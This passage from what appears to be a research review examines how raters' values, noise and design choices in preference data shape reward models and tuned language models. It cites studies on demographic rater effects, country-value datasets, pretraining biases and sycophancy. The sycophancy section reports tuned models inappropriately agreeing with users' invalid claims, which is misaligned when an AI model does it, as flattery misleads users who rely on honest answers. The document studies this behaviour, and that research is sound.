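The contrast between using separate raters and using the same raters throughout was sharper when the worse model differed less from the good one (20% of ratings changed). For majority labels in DICES, 25,000 ratings were enough with separate raters, but even 50,000, the most the team tried, were not enough with the same raters.

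The right number of raters therefore depends on the purpose. The usual three to five per item are too few to measure how opinion divides on datasets like DICES, where the best use of 1,000 ratings was 100 raters on ten conversations. A developer who needs only majority toxicity labels may do better with one rater per comment and more comments. These numbers are rough because the team tested no more than 100 raters per item and simulated the worse model's errors as random, whereas a real model might err consistently against one group's views.

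### Whether distressing work changes choices

Raters' answers could also shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from long exposure to distressing content, leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of judgements comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and collecting more labels from the same workforce wouldn't remove the difference.

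These values are illustrative, and the proposal is not based on data from raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Nobody has shown that people who compare chatbot answers experience similar strain, or that it changes their choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have designed an audit of models' answers to 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. One measure compares how often answers validate the user's feelings with how often they offer advice or resources. Under their hypothesis, validation will be highest on distressing prompts, whereas general training for a warm tone should raise it on all prompts.

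Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to try the audit on three versions of the openly available model Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so, as they acknowledge, the pilot can test the measures but not the effect of human raters' state. Even in a model trained on human choices, the predicted pattern could result from a company's deliberate design. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material and then giving everyone the same comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest similar controlled experiments, but note that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

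### Separating noise from disagreement

Suppose ten raters compare two answers and six choose A. Six may firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B, or all ten may be nearly indifferent, each choosing A 60% of the time. Adding raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish these cases. If the same people answer again, firm raters will all repeat their choices, while indifferent raters will do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Separating noise from disagreement therefore requires both several raters per item and repeated items. The same design could help show whether HateXplain's raters apply different thresholds.

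Rewording items and reversing the order of responses can show whether raters' answers depend on wording or order. Given the doubts about the reactor prompts, several people should first confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing. Reading behaviour may also offer a clue. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision.

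Showing raters some items twice to check their consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For a rater who would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That makes them a weak basis for excluding an individual rater, but repeats pooled across raters are enough to describe the consistency of a dataset.

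Some disagreements would pass all these tests without being differences in values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and replacing broad terms with more specific ones such as "accurate" or "complete".

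## Which raters' values reach the trained model

A rater's preference affects a chatbot's users only if training passes it on to the model. The most direct test is to tune two copies of the same model, each on a different group of raters' judgements, keep everything else the same, and compare how the copies behave. If the copy tuned on older raters' choices produced advice to charge a grown son rent more often than the copy tuned on younger raters' choices, the difference would have to come from the raters or from chance.

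### One model, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, ran this experiment with 1,095 people recruited through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotyped. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The team generated the responses with a model that lacks safety filtering, sometimes telling it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

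Country had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, but other rater characteristics did. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% higher than White raters', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. The paper describes such figures as percentage differences in the ratings themselves, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men agreed.

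The researchers then tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. For each comparison, they took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, tuned a copy of each model on each group's ratings, and had GPT-4o mini score the copies' answers. Averaged over the seven models, the copies tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, the copies tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and the copies tuned on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant, and the researchers treat them as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

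Black and conservative raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters approve of responses that stricter raters would reject, so tuning does less to steer the model away from them. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o mini rates emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but the original raters didn't judge the tuned models. Black participants might have found the model tuned on their own ratings the more emotionally aware of the two. The experiment is therefore evidence that differences between groups' ratings can affect a model, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model.

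The significance tests also don't account for chance in who took part and which responses they rated. Repeating the training on seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but all seven learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and another 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Each participant also judged a random handful of responses, so the two groups rated partly different responses. Ali and colleagues could estimate the effect of chance by tuning two copies of a model, each on a random half of the same group's ratings, and measuring how much the copies differ.

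### Rater group compared with design choices

The team also varied the rating scale, the aggregation rule and the training method, which was either DPO or GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to a prompt and shifts it towards those that score above their average. The table shows the gap between the tuned models' scores under each pair of conditions.

| What differed | Gap in toxicity | Gap in emotional awareness |
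|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | Not tested |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | Not tested |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 | Not tested |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

Replacing men's ratings with women's changed toxicity slightly less than changing the scale did, and much less than changing the aggregation rule or the training method. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO. A developer who recruits a balanced pool of raters and then takes a majority vote may therefore change the model more by taking the vote than by balancing the pool.

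Ali and colleagues argue that keeping all ratings works best because disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all gives the model more examples than keeping one label for each. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones left a very small set.

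The amount of data can't fully explain these results, though. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with an untuned model, almost as much as keeping all ratings (0.242) and more than using only the first rater's judgement (0.146). An average doesn't preserve who disagreed or how opinion was divided, so this result suggests that much of the benefit comes from cancelling out noise and keeping the strength of the ratings. The experiment is weaker evidence that minority views themselves made the models less toxic.

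### Country values taken from a survey

Raters' choices seldom isolate a single value. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The survey covers 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries. *PLURAL* keeps 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and drops those about people's habits or their perceptions of the world. It then selects 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the national population by sex, age and education.

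A language model received each respondent's answers to a group of questions, along with the person's demographic profile. It wrote a realistic request for advice, a response that fitted the answers and another that took a contrasting position. If a respondent had said that children should learn obedience, for instance, the preferred response might advise a parent to insist on a rule. Another step expanded the responses into the style of a chatbot. The resulting dataset has about 500,000 comparisons. No respondent saw them, so the preferences are what a language model inferred each person would choose.

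To check whether the generated responses preserved the survey's differences, the team used a classifier to predict respondents' countries. With five countries, it was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% from the generated responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from what the language model already associated with a country. But the survey answers evidently added something, because in a test for India, comparisons based on them improved a tuned model's cultural fit by 18.1%, while comparisons based on invented personas improved it by 7.0%.

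The main experiment tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that placed 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. Tuning reduced the average distance between a copy's scores and its country's GLOBE scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the untuned model which country the user came from reduced that distance by no more than 6.3%.

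Agarwal and colleagues also tuned copies on Community Alignment, which has raters in two of the five countries. This led to moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. They then asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. The table shows the estimated probability that people chose the response from the copy tuned on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
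|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.72 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Copy tuned on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 (not significant) | Not tested | 0.57 (not significant) |

The researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary prompts. The comparison between datasets also favours PLURAL, because every pair in it was built around a contrast in values. Community Alignment's raters could choose an answer for its format or relevance, so the dataset's weaker effect doesn't mean that those raters held less distinctive values.

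Even with such clear contrasts, the five trained copies preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real GLOBE profiles. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses instead of using DPO preserved 30%. The copies had therefore moved largely in the same direction, and part of each country's improvement may be a general shift that would have suited several countries. Comparing each copy's error with that of the copies tuned for other countries would separate this general shift from country-specific improvement.

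Tuning also barely changed the models' scores on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have prevented a larger change, since matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights for women.

### When the conversations are neutral

Raters might also pass on their opinions through choices unrelated to those opinions. An informal experiment tested for this effect, but it is described only in a forum post that the site's automated moderation rejected. It used only the PRISM conversations in which raters could choose any topic. Four copies of a very small model (half a billion parameters) were tuned, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, on about 600 pairs of responses per country. The copies then answered survey questions on unrelated subjects.

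No copy matched its own country's opinions reliably better than the other countries' opinions. The estimated advantage ranged from −0.033 for Chile to +0.022 for the United States on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and every confidence interval included zero. All four copies, including the Chilean and Mexican ones, were closest to American and British opinion. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, for example in how often they used colons, but a classifier could tell their answers apart only 52.7% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

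With such a small model and so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. At most, the result is a reason not to assume that a rater's country influences a model's opinions on every subject.

### Reward models and the groups they agree with

Researchers can also look for raters' values one step earlier, in the reward model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine published reward models on PRISM. They checked whether each model ranked each pair of responses in the same order as the participant who had scored it. For each of nine participant characteristics, they then calculated every group's agreement rate and the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

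The gaps were widest for religion, at 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points depending on the reward model. They were 3.5 to 8.4 points for ethnicity, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. This measure exaggerates differences for characteristics with many small groups, because a small group can have an unusually high or low rate by chance. For one reward model, a 10.1-point gap between religious groups was not statistically significant. Other gaps had very small p-values, but the tests treated all of a participant's comparisons as independent, which overstates the evidence.

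The gaps may also reflect the different conversations that PRISM's participants judged. One useful comparison in the study is between two reward models built on the same base model with different preference data. Their gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points for religion, and 8.1 and 5.1 points for location. The preference data may explain these differences, but the developers may also have used different training methods.

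### Features that earn a higher reward

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model to show what the HH-RLHF dataset adds. One version had learned from three datasets about answering questions, writing summaries and following instructions, and the other had learned from those three and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data were supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident.

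The researchers then estimated how each feature affected the reward:

reward of a text = α + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. Each pair of texts has its own α, which accounts for what the chosen and rejected texts have in common, including the prompt. A coefficient β, which the paper calls a feature imprint, is how many points the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

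Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Suppose one response is harmless but clumsy and another is harmful but eloquent, and they are otherwise alike. The model would score the harmless response 2.25 points lower before training and 1.28 points higher afterward. Raters' choices clearly affected what this model rewarded, but the imprint also reflects Anthropic's instructions to them, not just their own ideas of harm.

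The second version ranked 26% of the pairs in HH-RLHF against the human choice, down from 43% for the first. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked as the humans did, but on only 34% of those that both ranked the other way. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy data are partly responsible. That is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the raters. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model might also share a standard that some raters rejected, in which case the reward model would be failing to learn a real preference instead of correcting a mistake.

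### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model normally starts as a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, so it may have some preferences before it learns from any rater. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for possible one-word answers. They compared the ranks of words about agency (individual goals and ability) with those of words about communion (relationships with others).

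The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". But even the Llama models' ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words, on average 3.7 to 2.3, compared with 5 to 0 for the Gemma models.

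The same contrast appeared in how likely the original language models were to produce these words, even before instruction tuning. To see whether preference data would remove it, the team trained its own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking, while with roughly 100,000 it became small. However, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

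One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that longer answers follow the same pattern. Still, their controlled experiment changes how we should read audits of reward models. If a developer built a reward model on Gemma and found that it favoured family duty in the rent example, the raters might have contributed little to that preference.

Comparing copies of the same base model avoids most of this problem. In Ali's experiment, both copies in each comparison started with the same inherited values, so those values alone can't explain the difference between them, though they may still affect how much each copy learned. A fuller experiment would involve training at least two base models on each group's ratings and checking whether the difference between the groups is similar across them.

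### Agreement with the user

People often blame raters for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The usual explanation is that raters like responses that flatter them, so tuning teaches models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy in preference data, the instructions given to automated judges, and information about the user.

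For the preference data, a language model identified the claims a user had made, judged whether each was valid, and scored how much each response agreed with them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claims than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
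|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where visitors favoured agreement most strongly for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's visitors voted on answers to their own prompts, so the difference may come from the people, their questions or the task.

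The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so the study doesn't show how the preference would affect a model's behaviour. Even a weak preference in the data could have a large effect after tuning.

They did train models in the second part, but with automated judges instead of raters. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, which the team chose because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The rubric for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that "validate their views". For each value, the team used GRPO to tune two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The copies tuned for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those tuned for the opposites. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences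 went in both directions.

The third part required no training. Adding a short user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Increases for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the effect in real conversations could be larger or smaller.

We can't use these figures to rank the three sources, because the figures for the first measure which response people preferred and those for the other two measure how models behaved. They do show that a deployed chatbot's flattery is poor evidence of what its raters preferred, because a developer's rubric for an automated judge or a memory feature added after training can increase flattery even if no rater preferred it.

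### From small experiments to deployed models

The tuning experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters and usually a single round of training on one kind of data. Developers of commercial chatbots may combine example answers, human comparisons, automated judges and training on tasks with checkable answers, then add instructions when the chatbot is in use. A later stage could weaken or strengthen what an earlier one taught. Small experiments can show that raters' differences can reach a model and how their effect compares with that of another choice under the same conditions, but not how large the effect is in a particular commercial product.

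Larger models won't necessarily be easier to change. When Christian's team compared the original Llama and Gemma models, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. But more preference data usually narrowed the gap between the team's own reward models, and large developers can collect far more of it than most academic researchers.

These experiments also train each copy of the model on one group's ratings alone, whereas a real pool mixes groups. Pooling can turn two strong opposing preferences into one weak score. In Ali's study, replacing men's ratings with women's changed toxicity by 0.035. If the effect were proportional, increasing women's share of a pool from 50% to 70% would change toxicity by 0.007. It may not be, especially under majority voting, where a small change in the pool can reverse a close decision.

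A developer could directly test how the mix of raters affects its finished model. Starting from one copy saved late in training, it would train versions that differ only in their mix of raters, running all the remaining stages as usual. Members of each rater group would then judge the finished versions without knowing which was which. An outside researcher can run the same test on an open model if its developer has released the intermediate versions and the data for the later stages.
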